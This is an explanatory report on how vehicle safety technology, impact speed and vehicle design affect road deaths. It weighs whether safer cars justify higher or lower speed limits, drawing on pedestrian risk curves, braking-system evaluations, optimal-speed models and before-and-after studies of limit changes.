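The main reason was sampling. Investigators record nearly every fatal crash but miss many in which the pedestrian survives. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at 50 km/h and 10 die. If investigators record all 10 deaths but only one in five of the 90 survivors, their files contain 28 cases and the risk of death appears to be 36 percent rather than 10 percent.

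According to Grembek and colleagues, a 2010 review of eleven such studies judged only two methodologically sound, because only those two had corrected for the bias. An American study from 1964 also oversampled elderly people, who die more easily, and used travel speeds or speed limits in place of impact speeds. Road agencies in Australia and New Zealand have relied on a 2005 curve that puts a pedestrian's risk of death at 10 percent at 30 km/h, but the conference paper behind it gives no source for the figure.

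The latest American curves come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 involving people aged 16 or over. Severe crashes were overrepresented in their sample too, so they weighted the cases to make the mix of injuries match national figures. The table compares their results with those of Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, who used American crashes from 1994 to 1998.

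| Risk of death | Impact speed, Tefft | Impact speed, Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 25% | 52 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 50% | 65 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 75% | 77 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 90% | 88 km/h | 86 km/h |

European estimates are lower still. In German data, the risk of death reaches 10 percent at 56 km/h. A French study cited by Van den Berghe implies a risk of about 1 percent at 30 km/h, 6 percent at 50 and 18 percent at 60.

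Even on the corrected curves, 50 km/h is a dangerous speed at which to hit a pedestrian. Monfort and Mueller found that the risk of a serious or fatal injury reaches 10 percent at 24 km/h (15 mph) and 50 percent at 49 km/h (30 mph). Michigan Public (2024) reported that hitting the pedestrian about 5 mph slower lowers the risk from 50 to 32 percent. Grembek and colleagues cite a British finding that about half of pedestrian collisions occur at around 30 mph, so even a modest risk per collision adds up to many deaths.

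### Taller and heavier vehicles

The SUV share of registered American passenger vehicles grew from 30 to 57 percent between 2010 and 2023. A low car strikes an adult's legs and tends to roll the person onto the hood. A vehicle with a tall front strikes above the person's centre of gravity, injures the torso directly and is more likely to throw the person forward, where it can run them over.

In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the hood's leading edge was 75 cm high on the median car and 109 cm high on the median pickup. At 15 mph, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury was 9 percent when hit by the car and 11 percent when hit by the pickup. At 35 mph, it was 52 percent for the car and 91 percent for the pickup. The American risk curve for an ordinary car was close to the German curve, so taller vehicles may explain most of the difference between the two countries.

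The sample contained fewer than 20 pickups, so the 91 percent figure is uncertain, and the effect of height on deaths alone was not statistically significant. But a 2023 IIHS study, described in PropertyCasualty360's *Walkers beware top states for pedestrian fatalities* (2025), found that pickups, SUVs and vans with hoods above 40 inches (102 cm) were 45 percent more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit than cars and other vehicles with lower hoods.

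A vehicle's weight probably matters less to a pedestrian than its height, because even a small car is many times heavier than a person. In a simple collision without rebound, a 1,000 kg car brings a 75 kg pedestrian to 93 percent of the car's initial speed, and a 3,000 kg SUV brings them to 98 percent. Weight matters much more to people in other cars.

### Gains for people inside cars

Vehicle improvements have greatly benefited occupants. Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 600,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. Other features that protect people in a crash, such as airbags, stronger structures and collapsible steering columns, saved most of the rest.

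Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. In a 2007 review, Susan Ferguson found that it reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by about 30 to 50 percent for cars and 50 to 70 percent for SUVs, which roll over more easily. It had little effect on multi-vehicle crashes overall. It cannot increase the tires' grip, so a car that enters a bend fast enough will still leave the road.

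The largest recent evaluation of automatic emergency braking (AEB) is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers. PARTS linked the equipment lists of 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. The data did not include how far each car had travelled, so PARTS compared how often cars ran into the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle ran into them, which a car's own AEB should not affect. If cars without AEB strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with AEB strike 51 for the same number, AEB has cut these crashes by 49 percent.

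| System and crash type | All crashes studied | Fatal or serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| AEB, running into the vehicle in front | 49% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Lane warning, keeping and centring, leaving the road alone | 4% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% fewer | 10% fewer |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved, from a 45.5 percent reduction for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. It reduces fatal and serious crashes by less than crashes in general, perhaps because many of the fatal and serious ones involve high speeds or impaired drivers. The PARTS data showed which cars had each system but not whether the driver had switched it off.

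Newer systems also work at higher speeds. IIHS used to test automatic emergency braking at 12 and 25 mph, but stopped in 2022 because nearly every car earned the top rating. The replacement test uses speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets, according to AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025). IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, compared with three of the first ten small SUVs tested the year before. Some systems still had difficulty with motorcycles.

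Junctions and slippery roads are harder for automatic emergency braking (AEB). In November 2026, Automotive Fleet reported on tests of four 2026 models by the American Automobile Association (AAA). All four avoided collisions in standard junction scenarios, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that cars with AEB made up 31 percent of the cars that hit the vehicle in front on ice or frost, but 21 percent on dry roads. Their share of the struck cars was slightly lower on ice than on dry roads, so it is unlikely that icy places have more cars with AEB. PARTS found similar patterns on curves and among older drivers, but cautions that these are associations and not measurements of how well AEB works.

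### Gains for people outside cars

Pedestrians and cyclists have gained much less. The 8.5 percent reduction that PARTS measured for pedestrian AEB has a 95 percent confidence range of 3.6 to 13.2 percent, and the range for fatal and serious crashes is 1.5 to 17.8 percent. Monfort and Mueller cite a theoretical study in which high-performing systems would prevent at least 84 percent of pedestrian deaths, far above the reductions measured in cars built up to 2023.

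IIHS's earlier *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) found that pedestrian AEB reduced crashes by 27 percent, but found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The lower PARTS figure is the better guide to American cars as a whole because it covers newer models from nine manufacturers.

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking has improved at night on test tracks. According to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the systems AAA tested avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. Results varied by model, and at night some cars failed to detect the dummy when it wore high-visibility clothing.

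American pedestrian deaths fell in the first half of 2025 by more than in any year since the Governors Highway Safety Association began tracking them 15 years earlier. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) notes that the association's report mentioned pedestrian AEB as helpful but did not identify a cause for the fall. The PARTS figures suggest AEB could account for only part of a large drop, since many cars on the road still lack it.

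### Whether drivers use up the gains

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. In his account, drivers weigh the time saved by going fast against the danger. A seat belt or padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to them, which gives them more reason to drive fast. Peltzman compared American death rates after the federal vehicle standards of the 1960s with a projection from earlier years, and concluded that the standards had not reduced total deaths. In his data over time, there were fewer occupant deaths but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal crashes.

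The argument has some experimental support. In a 1980s trial with Munich taxis, those with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and observers saw the drivers with anti-lock brakes take sharper turns and keep their lanes less well.

But Peltzman's result depended heavily on his projection of what would have happened without the standards, and later researchers using other models got different results. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea on American seat belt laws in 2003. They found that belt use reduced occupant deaths, though by less than official estimates had assumed, and they found no significant rise in deaths among people outside the car. Cars with stability control have also had far fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes, even with any riskier driving included, which is hard to reconcile with a complete offset. Speeds on Montana's interstates stayed flat from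 2000 to 2007, which is also evidence against a complete offset.

Drivers may respond more to equipment they can feel. Anti-lock brakes change how the car handles every time the driver brakes hard, while automatic emergency braking (AEB) does nothing noticeable until an emergency.

Under the Power Model with an exponent of 5.5, drivers would cancel the benefit of a technology that halved deaths only if mean speed rose by 13 percent, from 50 to about 57 km/h. Speed surveys would easily detect that. A 10 percent reduction, like the one PARTS found for serious pedestrian crashes, would disappear if mean speed rose by about 1 km/h, assuming the same exponent applies to pedestrians. So the evidence suggests that faster driving is unlikely to cancel all of the gains for occupants, but a speed increase too small for most studies to detect could cancel the much smaller gains for pedestrians.

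### Why speed matters more in newer cars

Elvik and colleagues found no sign that safety technology has made speed less important. Their exponent for injury crashes is 3.9, nearly double the 2.1 that Elvik estimated in 2013 from mostly older studies. A given percentage change in speed now seems to affect a larger share of the remaining injury crashes than it once did.

Better brakes and stability control may make small differences in speed matter more. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits the pedestrian before braking at either 50 or 55 km/h, so the extra 5 km/h makes the crash worse but doesn't cause it. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 19 m from 50 km/h and avoids the crash, but from 55 km/h it needs 22 m and hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

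The timing fits Elvik and colleagues' explanation, since cars with stability control accounted for 1 percent of car kilometres in Norway in 1996 and 86 percent in 2018. On roads where traffic started at around 55 km/h, two British studies from 2004 and 2005 gave exponents of about 1.5, an Australian one from 2007 gave 6.5 and a Canadian one from 2015 gave 10.3. However, the British studies measured the effect of speed cameras and the others that of lower limits, so the increase may have little to do with the cars. Elvik and colleagues warn against reading too much into so few results. To test their explanation, researchers would need to compare cars with and without these systems on the same roads, before and after the same change in speed.

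## Whether safer vehicles justify higher or lower limits

A safer car lets a driver go faster at the same risk or keep to the old speed at lower risk. Politicians who cite better vehicles usually want to use some of that safety gain to allow higher speeds. People who want lower limits need another reason, because a safer car does not by itself make the old limit too high.

### The British proposal for 80 mph

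In autumn 2011 Britain's transport secretary, Philip Hammond, proposed raising the motorway limit in England and Wales from 70 to 80 mph for cars, light vans and motorcycles. In the Department for Transport's *Government proposes 80 miles per hour motorway speed limit* (2011), ministers argued that "vehicles have changed dramatically since the current national speed limit was set" and credited safer cars with part of a fall of more than 75 percent in British road deaths since 1965. They also argued that "safety cannot be the only consideration", because shorter journeys would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

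Ministers also pointed out that 49 percent of drivers already broke the 70 mph limit. Full Fact's *Speed limit rise* (2011) quotes Hammond as saying that if half the population routinely breaks a law, "it's actually the law that needs looking at". The Association of British Drivers, a lobby group, agreed. Its adviser Malcolm Heymer said in Road Safety GB's *New transport secretary less enthusiastic about motorway limit increase* (2012) that few cars in 1965 could cruise much above 70 mph, whereas an average modern car cruises easily at 80. The 85th-percentile speed on motorways was already 79 mph.

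The transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker calculated that deaths per kilometre driven had fallen to less than a thirteenth of the 1965 rate by 2010, and he credited safer roads and drivers as well as safer vehicles. If Britain had accepted the 1965 risk, traffic could have gone nearly twice as fast under the Power Model with an exponent of 4 (13^(1/4) ≈ 1.9). Nobody proposed the 130 mph limit this implies, so even supporters of an 80 mph limit wanted to keep most of the gain as safety.

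Both sides expected a similar change in traffic speed. In Channel 4 News' *Motorway speed limit set to be raised to 80mph* (2011), Hammond cited Denmark, where average speeds rose by only about 2.5 mph after the limit was raised. The Transport Research Laboratory assumed a rise of 2.4 mph for Britain and estimated that it would cause about 18 more motorway deaths a year, on top of the 118 in 2010. The Power Model gives nearly the same estimate, with 14 percent more deaths for a rise of 2.4 mph from about 70 mph. An average driver would save just under three minutes on a 100-mile trip.

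Heydecker doubted that most drivers would save even that much, because traffic on a busy motorway moves below the limit. A car braking from 80 mph would still be doing about 40 mph where a car braking from 70 mph would have stopped. Lorries and coaches would keep their lower limits, so cars would come up behind them faster and more often. Police would probably keep their enforcement tolerance, so drivers could expect to reach 90 mph before anyone stopped them. David Williams of the motorists' group GEM, quoted in Road Safety GB's *80mph motorway limit* (2011), expected "a disaster" for road safety.

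The government had hoped to make the change in early 2013. By then Hammond had become defence secretary, and the new transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, was less keen. TransportXtra's *80mph limit plan hurtles to scrapheap* (2013) reported in February that the plan had lost momentum with Hammond's departure. In June McLoughlin called it "not a priority", according to Zemo Partnership's *Motorway speed limit rise to 80mph 'off the agenda'* (2013). The plan seems to have been dropped because the minister changed, not because anyone had settled what speed limit safer cars justify.

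### Proposals in 2026

American legislators have used the same argument. Cliff Bentz, who sponsored a bill to raise Oregon's interstate limit from 65 to 75 mph, said that airbags, GPS and seat belts had made the existing limits less necessary (Insurance Journal, 2015).

The Auto Wire's *Missouri lawmakers consider raising rural interstate speed limits* (2026) linked a Missouri bill allowing 75 mph on some rural roads to "increasingly safer vehicles". The supporters it described argued mainly that many drivers already travel at or above the current 70 mph limit. Land Line's *Missouri lawmakers say it's time to speed things up* (2026) reported that by June legislators had approved what would be the state's first increase in more than three decades.

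Other current proposals don't depend on safer cars. In December 2026 Nick Kupper, an Arizona state representative, proposed a trial with no speed limit on a rural highway. He thinks drivers might slow down and crash less without one (Chenoweth, 2026, *Bill would see how drivers on a rural highway behave*). In Sweden, Danieli proposes a limit of 130 km/h on motorways in *Ur vägen! 12 reformer för friare biltrafik*, a report for the think tank Timbro. Danieli argues that Swedish rules for drivers are stricter than those of comparable countries, often without evidence that they improve safety.

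The British public remains divided over raising the motorway speed limit from 70 to 80 mph. *Older drivers are likely to reject 80mph motorway speed proposal* (Salisbury, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in which 54 percent wanted to keep the 70 mph limit. Among people over 65, 64 percent wanted to keep it, compared with 47 percent of those aged 18 to 24. The company DrivingExperience.com commissioned the survey, and the government had made no new proposal.

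### The speed with the lowest total cost

Hammond's department believed that 80 mph offered the best balance of costs and benefits. Economists call such a limit the optimal speed limit. The simplest model counts only time and crashes. At speed v, each kilometre costs

C(v) = w/v + a·v^k

where w is the value of an hour of travel, a sets the general level of crash costs, and k determines how steeply they rise with speed. Driving faster reduces the time cost and increases the crash cost. The total is lowest where a small increase in speed saves exactly as much time as it adds in crash costs:

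w/v² = k·a·v^(k−1)

Solving for v gives the best speed:

v* = (w/(k·a))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 4, the outer exponent is one fifth, so large changes in costs change the best speed only slightly. The last column of the table uses a road with a best speed of 100 km/h as the baseline.

| Change | Effect on the best speed | New best speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash costs halve | 15% higher | 115 km/h |
| The value placed on a life doubles | 13% lower | 87 km/h |
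| The value of travel time falls by 30% | 7% lower | 93 km/h |

The second row assumes that all crash costs rise in line with the value of a life.

In the model, a safer car always raises the best speed if nothing else changes, which supports Hammond's side. But the higher speed uses up most of the safety gain. If crash costs halve and traffic then goes 15 percent faster, the crash cost per kilometre falls by only 13 percent overall (0.5 × 1.15⁴ ≈ 0.87). Someone who thinks the full reduction in deaths should be kept will reject that trade, however accurate the figures for w and a are.

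The result also depends on k staying the same, and the estimated exponent for injury crashes has risen from 2.1 to 3.9. If better cars halve crash costs at the present speed and k stays at 2.1, the best speed rises by 25 percent. If k also rises to 3.9, the best speed rises by only 1.5 percent, because each extra km/h adds almost as much crash cost as before. Better cars may not be the reason for the higher exponent. Still, a fall in total deaths is not enough to show that a higher limit is justified, because that depends on how many deaths the extra speed would add.

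The model omits fuel, pollution, noise and the cost of policing. It does not distinguish harm to the driver from harm to other people, and leaves out people who stop walking or cycling because of fast traffic. All cars in the model are equally safe, although in reality old and new cars share the road for many years. The model also gives a best travel speed, which is the same as the best limit only if drivers drive at exactly the limit.

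### Van Benthem's study of American freeways

Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, used real changes in limits to estimate many of the missing costs. When Congress allowed 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987, similar highways without the interstate label had to stay at 55. Van Benthem compared the two groups of roads in California, Oregon and Washington before and after the change, so trends that affected both groups, such as safer cars and greater seat belt use, largely cancel out. To estimate the effect on speeds, the study also used the limit increases that followed the end of the national limit.

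When the limit went up by 10 mph, traffic went 3 to 4 mph faster. Crashes rose by 9 to 15 percent and fatal crashes by 34 to 60 percent. Near the roads, carbon monoxide rose by 14 to 24 percent, nitrogen oxides by 8 to 15 percent and ozone by 1 to 11 percent. The rate of fetal deaths in late pregnancy was about 9 percent higher.

The increase in fatal crashes is plausible, though it looks large for such a small change in speed. If traffic had been traveling at about 60 mph, the Power Model with an exponent of 5.5 would predict 31 to 43 percent more deaths. But the estimated increase in crashes rests on small numbers, since Oregon's rural interstates had only about 24 fatal crashes a year before the change. The health effects are less certain. Only 31 pollution monitors within three miles of the affected roads had data from both periods, and the estimate of additional late fetal deaths in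 California ranged from 4 to 36 a year, depending on how van Benthem drew the zones around the roads.

Van Benthem estimated that the higher limit in Oregon and Washington saved time worth $156 million a year and cost $345 million. Including adults' illness and early death from pollution raised the cost to 3.5 times the benefit. Across different assumptions, the costs were two to seven times the benefits.

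The result can also be expressed as a threshold for the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that people or governments will pay to prevent one expected death. The higher limit would have been worthwhile for society only if that value was below $0.9 million to $2.0 million, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency used about $7.4 million. But a driver who counted only private costs, such as fuel and the risk of being hurt, would gain from driving faster at any value up to $6.0 million. Many drivers could therefore reasonably choose a speed that was too high for society. Van Benthem concluded that the best limit was slightly below 55 mph, because slowing down further would have done little to reduce fuel use or pollution.

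The Regulatory Review's *Do Lower Speed Limits Cost Society Less?* objects that the data come from the 1980s and 1990s, and that safer, cleaner cars may since have made the harm to others smaller than the private benefit. Van Benthem partly agrees. In newer cars, emissions start to rise sharply at around 65 mph instead of 55, so going from 55 to 65 would now cause little extra pollution.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Pollution's health effects made up about half of the total cost. Without them, the higher limit would still have been worthwhile only at a value of life below $2.8 million. If safer cars had also halved the cost of the extra crashes, the remaining costs would have been about $150 million a year, almost the same as the $156 million benefit. On those assumptions, the best limit would be between 55 and 65 mph. That is higher than van Benthem's answer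 for the 1980s but well below the 75 to 85 mph that some states now allow or propose. At those speeds, emissions rise steeply even in newer cars, and van Benthem expects the gap between private and social costs to remain large.

### Optimal limits in towns

Few road authorities would accept the economic method's results for towns. Elvik (2018), in *How can the notion of optimal speed limits best be applied*, reviewed thirty years of estimates and found that optimal limits had tended to rise. The table shows the two sets for Norway.

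| Norwegian road | Actual limit | Optimal limit, 2002 estimate | Optimal limit, 2017 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural highway | 80 km/h | 70 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Main road in a town | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Residential access road | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 60 km/h |

One reason was that travel became safer. Injury costs per vehicle kilometre fell by at least half on every class of road between 1993–2000 and 2010–2015. The other reason was that, from 1999 to 2013, Norwegian officials nearly tripled the value they assigned to an hour in a car but raised the value of preventing a death by only 75 percent.

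An hour in a car is valued at 235 kroner, so driving a kilometre on a residential street costs 7.8 kroner in time at 30 km/h and 3.9 at 60 km/h. If traffic speeds up from 30 to 60 km/h, the injury cost rises from about 0.5 to 2.3 kroner per kilometre. The time saved is worth more than twice the cost of the added injuries, so the total cost is lower at 60 km/h.

Elvik rejects the implication that Norway has too few deaths and injuries on its roads. An analyst's task, in Elvik's view, is to help a government reach its goals, which in Norway include fewer injuries and more walking and cycling. But this view of the analyst's role doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. A better reason to distrust the calculation is that it covers only motor traffic. It leaves out the time, comfort and health that people lose when fast cars discourage them from walking and cycling.

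Elvik added these effects in two invented examples. In each, a town lowers the limit on one kilometre of street from 50 to 30 km/h, and mean speed falls from 49.5 to 41.3 km/h. In the first example, pedestrians and cyclists make up 4.5 percent of the traffic and few people change how they travel. Over ten years, drivers lose the equivalent of 31.6 million kroner, while pedestrians and cyclists gain 6.8 million. In the second, pedestrians and cyclists make up 17 percent of the traffic and more people change how they travel. Drivers lose 31.1 million, and the gains come to about 80 million.

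When Elvik changed only the traffic mix or only the willingness to switch, the losses were larger than the gains. The case for a lower limit therefore depends heavily on the street. A count of pedestrians may also understate their interest in slow traffic, because it misses people who already stay away because of fast cars.

Estimates from other countries show how much the best speed depends on the values assigned to injuries and travel time. On an Australian residential street with a 60 km/h limit, the best speed was 55 km/h when the researcher valued injuries mainly by lost output, and 50 km/h when he used what people would pay to avoid them. On an Iranian freeway with a 110 km/h limit, the best speed was only 73 km/h, largely because low incomes reduced the value placed on travel time.

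### Speeds that a body can survive

Under the Safe System, engineers don't weigh injuries against travel time. They use boundary speeds, the highest safe travel speeds for each type of crash on a given road in a given vehicle. The Swedish researcher Claes Tingvall has co-written three sets of these speeds since 1999, each for a more advanced car. The table compares the oldest set with the latest, from *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, 2023).

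| Crash that the road makes possible | Tingvall and Haworth, 1999 | Rizzi and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h | 40 km/h with clear sightlines, 5–7 km/h without |
| Two vehicles crossing at a junction | 50 km/h | 60 km/h, or 40 with lorries or motorcycles |
| Head-on | 70 km/h | 80 km/h, or 50 with lorries |
| None of these, and barriers along the road | 100 km/h or more | 100 km/h or more |

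In 1999 Tingvall and Narelle Haworth assumed a car with the best crash rating of the time, belted occupants and a driver who kept to the limit. They also assumed the car would crash at its full travel speed, because cars could not yet brake by themselves.

In *Cars Are Driven on Roads, Joint Visions and Modern Technologies* (2011), Eugensson, Ivarsson and colleagues also took automatic braking into account. They came from Volvo and the Swedish road authority, and wanted to agree where the carmaker's responsibility ended and the road builder's began. Their example for pedestrians was 40 km/h, reasoning that the car would brake to 30 km/h before impact and that a soft front would prevent serious injury at that speed. For head-on crashes they gave 80 km/h, with a barrier between the two directions on any faster road.

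#### The head-on figure

Rizzi and colleagues also arrived at 80 km/h. They judged that the occupants of two similar cars built in 2030 would escape serious injury if each car was travelling at 60 km/h when they met. They then assumed that automatic braking would take 20 km/h off each car's speed, given about one second of warning:

60 km/h survivable + 20 km/h shed by braking = 80 km/h

The limit has to be lower where a car could hit a lorry head-on. The lorry hardly slows in the collision, so the car's speed changes by nearly the full closing speed. To keep that change to 60 km/h, neither vehicle can be travelling faster than 30 km/h on impact. Allowing 20 km/h for braking before impact gives a limit of 50 km/h.

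The 80 km/h figure is optimistic by present standards about both the survivable crash speed and the effect of automatic braking. In American crash data that Rizzi and colleagues cite, the risk of serious injury in a head-on crash reaches 10 percent at 53 km/h and 50 percent at 76 km/h. Braking also helps much less when only the corners of the cars meet, because the system has little time to recognise the danger. If the system failed completely, two cars at the recommended speed would hit each other at 80 km/h, well above the survivable speed.

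Even so, 80 km/h is below many existing limits. England's default on an undivided rural road is 60 mph, or 97 km/h. The Swedish figures therefore support a lower limit there even after cars improve, though the cut would be 17 km/h with the 2030 car instead of 27 km/h with the 1999 car. On a motorway with barriers on both sides, the same method sets no maximum below 100 km/h and gives little reason to cut a limit.

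#### Why towns get two figures

Eugensson and colleagues accepted that a car might hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h. In 2023, Rizzi and colleagues assumed a different car and also set a stricter goal. They wanted the car to avoid hitting the pedestrian at all, because even a slow car can knock someone down and the fall can cause serious injury. Under that goal, the limit depends only on whether the car can stop in time.

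The group assumed that a car starts full braking about half a second after detecting someone. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needs 13 m and 1.9 seconds to stop from 40 km/h. On a street with clear sightlines, the sensors can cover the pavement well enough to show that nobody could reach the car's path in that time, so 40 km/h is acceptable.

Parked cars hide pedestrians until they step out. If a child appears 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car hits the child at about 27 km/h. At 6 km/h, the same car stops in about a metre. Better sensors don't help, because cameras and radar can't reliably detect a child behind a parked van. For traffic to move safely at more than walking pace on these streets, a town would have to remove the parking or separate people from cars.

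These recommendations are the consensus judgment of seven road safety specialists from the Swedish road authority, an insurer, the car safety industry and consultancies, who used crash data as a guide. They assumed that the other vehicle in a collision would also be from 2030 or later, and they did not expect Swedish traffic to meet this condition until about 2050. They acknowledged that very old people would still face a higher risk.

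The figures also depend on a speed control that drivers cannot override. In the group's scenario, a car never goes too fast to stop within the range of its sensors, and it slows automatically on ice or where something blocks the view. Rizzi and colleagues concede that others could challenge this assumption. Without such a control, a driver could pass a row of parked cars at 60 km/h, and the 40 km/h and walking-pace figures would not protect anyone.

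### When better vehicles argue for a lower limit

Safer cars raise the best speed in the economic model, and they raised the boundary speed for head-on crashes from 70 to 80 km/h in the Swedish work. Arguing that better vehicles justify a lower limit requires at least one of five additional premises.

**A stricter safety goal** had the largest effect in the Swedish figures. On a street lined with parked cars, the boundary speed fell from 30 km/h to walking pace even as cars improved, because the group no longer accepted any impact with a pedestrian. Better vehicles make this stricter goal realistic. When drivers had to react and brake by themselves, some collisions were unavoidable at any useful speed. If a car can avoid nearly all of them at 40 km/h, the deaths at 50 look more like a choice. That is a moral judgement, and someone who accepts the Norwegian calculation can consistently reject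 it.

**People outside the car.** Suppose occupants bear half of the crash costs on a road and other people bear the rest, and a new car halves only the occupants' share. Total crash costs fall by a quarter, so with k = 4 the best speed rises by 6 percent. A driver who considers only the people in the car will want to go 15 percent faster. The limit then has to restrain drivers more, but the best limit is still slightly higher than before. It falls only if the new vehicles are also more dangerous to others. In this example, taller fronts or greater weight would have to raise the costs to people outside the car by more than half.

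**A higher value on life.** If the value placed on a life doubles while safer cars halve crash costs, the best speed stays the same, and raising that value further lowers it. Governments tend to raise the value of life as incomes grow, but they also raise the value of time. In Norway the value of time rose faster, which by itself would raise the best speed by about 10 percent in the simple model.

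**Lower value of travel time.** Unlike a change in the value of life, this change can come directly from the vehicle. If people can work or sleep in a driverless car, they lose less from a longer journey. A 30 percent fall in the value of travel time lowers the best speed by 7 percent, which offsets about half of the increase from halving crash costs.

Nearly every driver on Mill Road, the invented street, would break a 20 mph limit if the town changed only the sign. If cars kept to the limit automatically, traffic would slow to 20 mph without constant policing, so a limit that was once pointless could become worthwhile. But such cars would also slow most of the traffic on Mill Road under the present 30 mph limit. Better compliance supports a lower limit only where the authority had kept the limit high because it expected drivers to ignore a lower one.

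## What happened when limits were raised or lowered

In the before-and-after studies that Grembek and colleagues reviewed, average speed changed by only 20 to 40 percent of the change in the speed limit. Lowering a limit by 5 mph therefore slows traffic by about 1 or 2 mph, or perhaps 3 mph with stronger enforcement. Casualties often change by more than one would expect from such small changes in speed, but changes in casualties are much harder to measure than changes in speed.

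### From the sign to the speed of traffic

| Roads | Limits compared | Difference in mean speed | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, through roads in towns | 30 to 20 mph | −3.3 mph | 33% |
| Wrexham, five roads restored to 30 mph | 20 to 30 mph | +2.4 mph | 24% |
| Belfast city centre | 30 to 20 mph | −0.8 mph | 8% |
| Milan, matched streets | 50 and 30 km/h | −2.3 km/h | 11% |
| Sweden, undivided rural roads | 90 to 80 km/h | about −3 km/h | 30% |
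| Sweden, motorways | 110 to 120 km/h | about +3 km/h | 30% |
| France, undivided rural roads | 90 to 80 km/h | about −3.5 km/h | 35% |

The Welsh speeds come from Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data*, which covers 38 sites on main through roads and about 6 million vehicles in each monitoring period. The roads were largely free of humps and other obstacles, so the main change was the sign. Mean speed was 28.5 mph in the summer of 2023, just before the new default limit, and 24.5 mph that winter. By summer 2025 it had risen to 25.2 mph, the highest since the change. About half of drivers were then travelling at 24 mph or less, compared with 23 percent before the change.

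Five more sites, all in Wrexham, went back to 30 mph during the summer of 2025. Mean speed there had fallen from 29.6 mph in 2023 to 25.5 mph in July 2025. In September, under the restored limit, it was 27.9 mph, a rise of only 2.4 mph after the earlier fall of 4.1 mph. Drivers may still have been going slower out of habit, and that habit may fade. Transport for Wales had just two weeks of data after the change and warns against applying the result to other roads.

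The effect was much smaller on Milan's 30 km/h streets. Orsi, Venverloo and colleagues (2025) analysed 51 million speed readings collected from devices in ordinary vehicles over four months of 2023. They matched each of 1,694 stretches of 30 km/h street with the five most similar-looking 50 km/h stretches of the same road class. To measure similarity, they used software to label every pixel in Google Street View images as road, building, pavement and so on, then counted how many pixels had the same label. Average speed was 27.2 km/h on the 30 km/h streets and 29.5 km/h on the matched ones.

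Even this small difference may overstate the signs' effect. Milan may have chosen streets where traffic was already slow, for reasons that a photograph doesn't show, such as a nearby school. So Orsi and colleagues also compared speeds in two districts, Porta Volta and Isola, for three weeks before and three weeks after the city lowered the limit. Average speed went from 23.3 to 22.7 km/h in one and from 25.5 to 25.7 km/h in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

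Only about one vehicle in eight in these districts was exceeding 30 km/h before the new signs went up, so most drivers did not need to slow down. But that share did not fall afterwards, which suggests that the drivers the limit was aimed at ignored it, at least in the first month.

Street layout made more difference. When Orsi and colleagues divided Milan's 30 km/h streets into a faster and a slower half, the slower streets were on average 13 m narrower from building to building and 49 m shorter between junctions. They also had fewer lanes and less open views. The pattern was similar in Amsterdam and, for the physical layout, on 60 km/h roads in Dubai. These are correlations, and a narrow street may also be slow because it is congested.

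The group then trained a model to predict speeds if Milan extended the 30 km/h limit to 1,959 km of its smaller streets. On 17 percent of that length, the 85th-percentile speed would be below 30 km/h with no further work. On 42 percent it would be above 40 km/h, and the group advises the city to redesign those streets, enforce the limit or leave them out of the extension. The model's typical error is about 5 km/h, so it is more useful for sorting streets into groups than for assessing a single street.

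Results were also weak in Belfast, where 76 city-centre streets got a 20 mph limit in 2016, without humps or narrowing. A team led from Queen's University Belfast found that average speed had fallen by only 0.2 mph after one year and 0.8 mph after three. Casualties were 22 percent lower after three years, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance, so the study doesn't settle whether the limit reduced them.

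When a speed limit changes, traffic speeds change by only a fraction as much, for several reasons. Some drivers are already below the new limit, and others are stuck behind them or in a queue. Many choose their speed by how wide and straight the road is, which a new sign doesn't change. Police also allow some leeway above the limit. Welsh police have usually treated speeds under 26 mph as compliant on a 20 mph road, so a driver who used to do 30 could avoid a penalty by slowing down by about 5 mph instead of 10.

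### After limits went up

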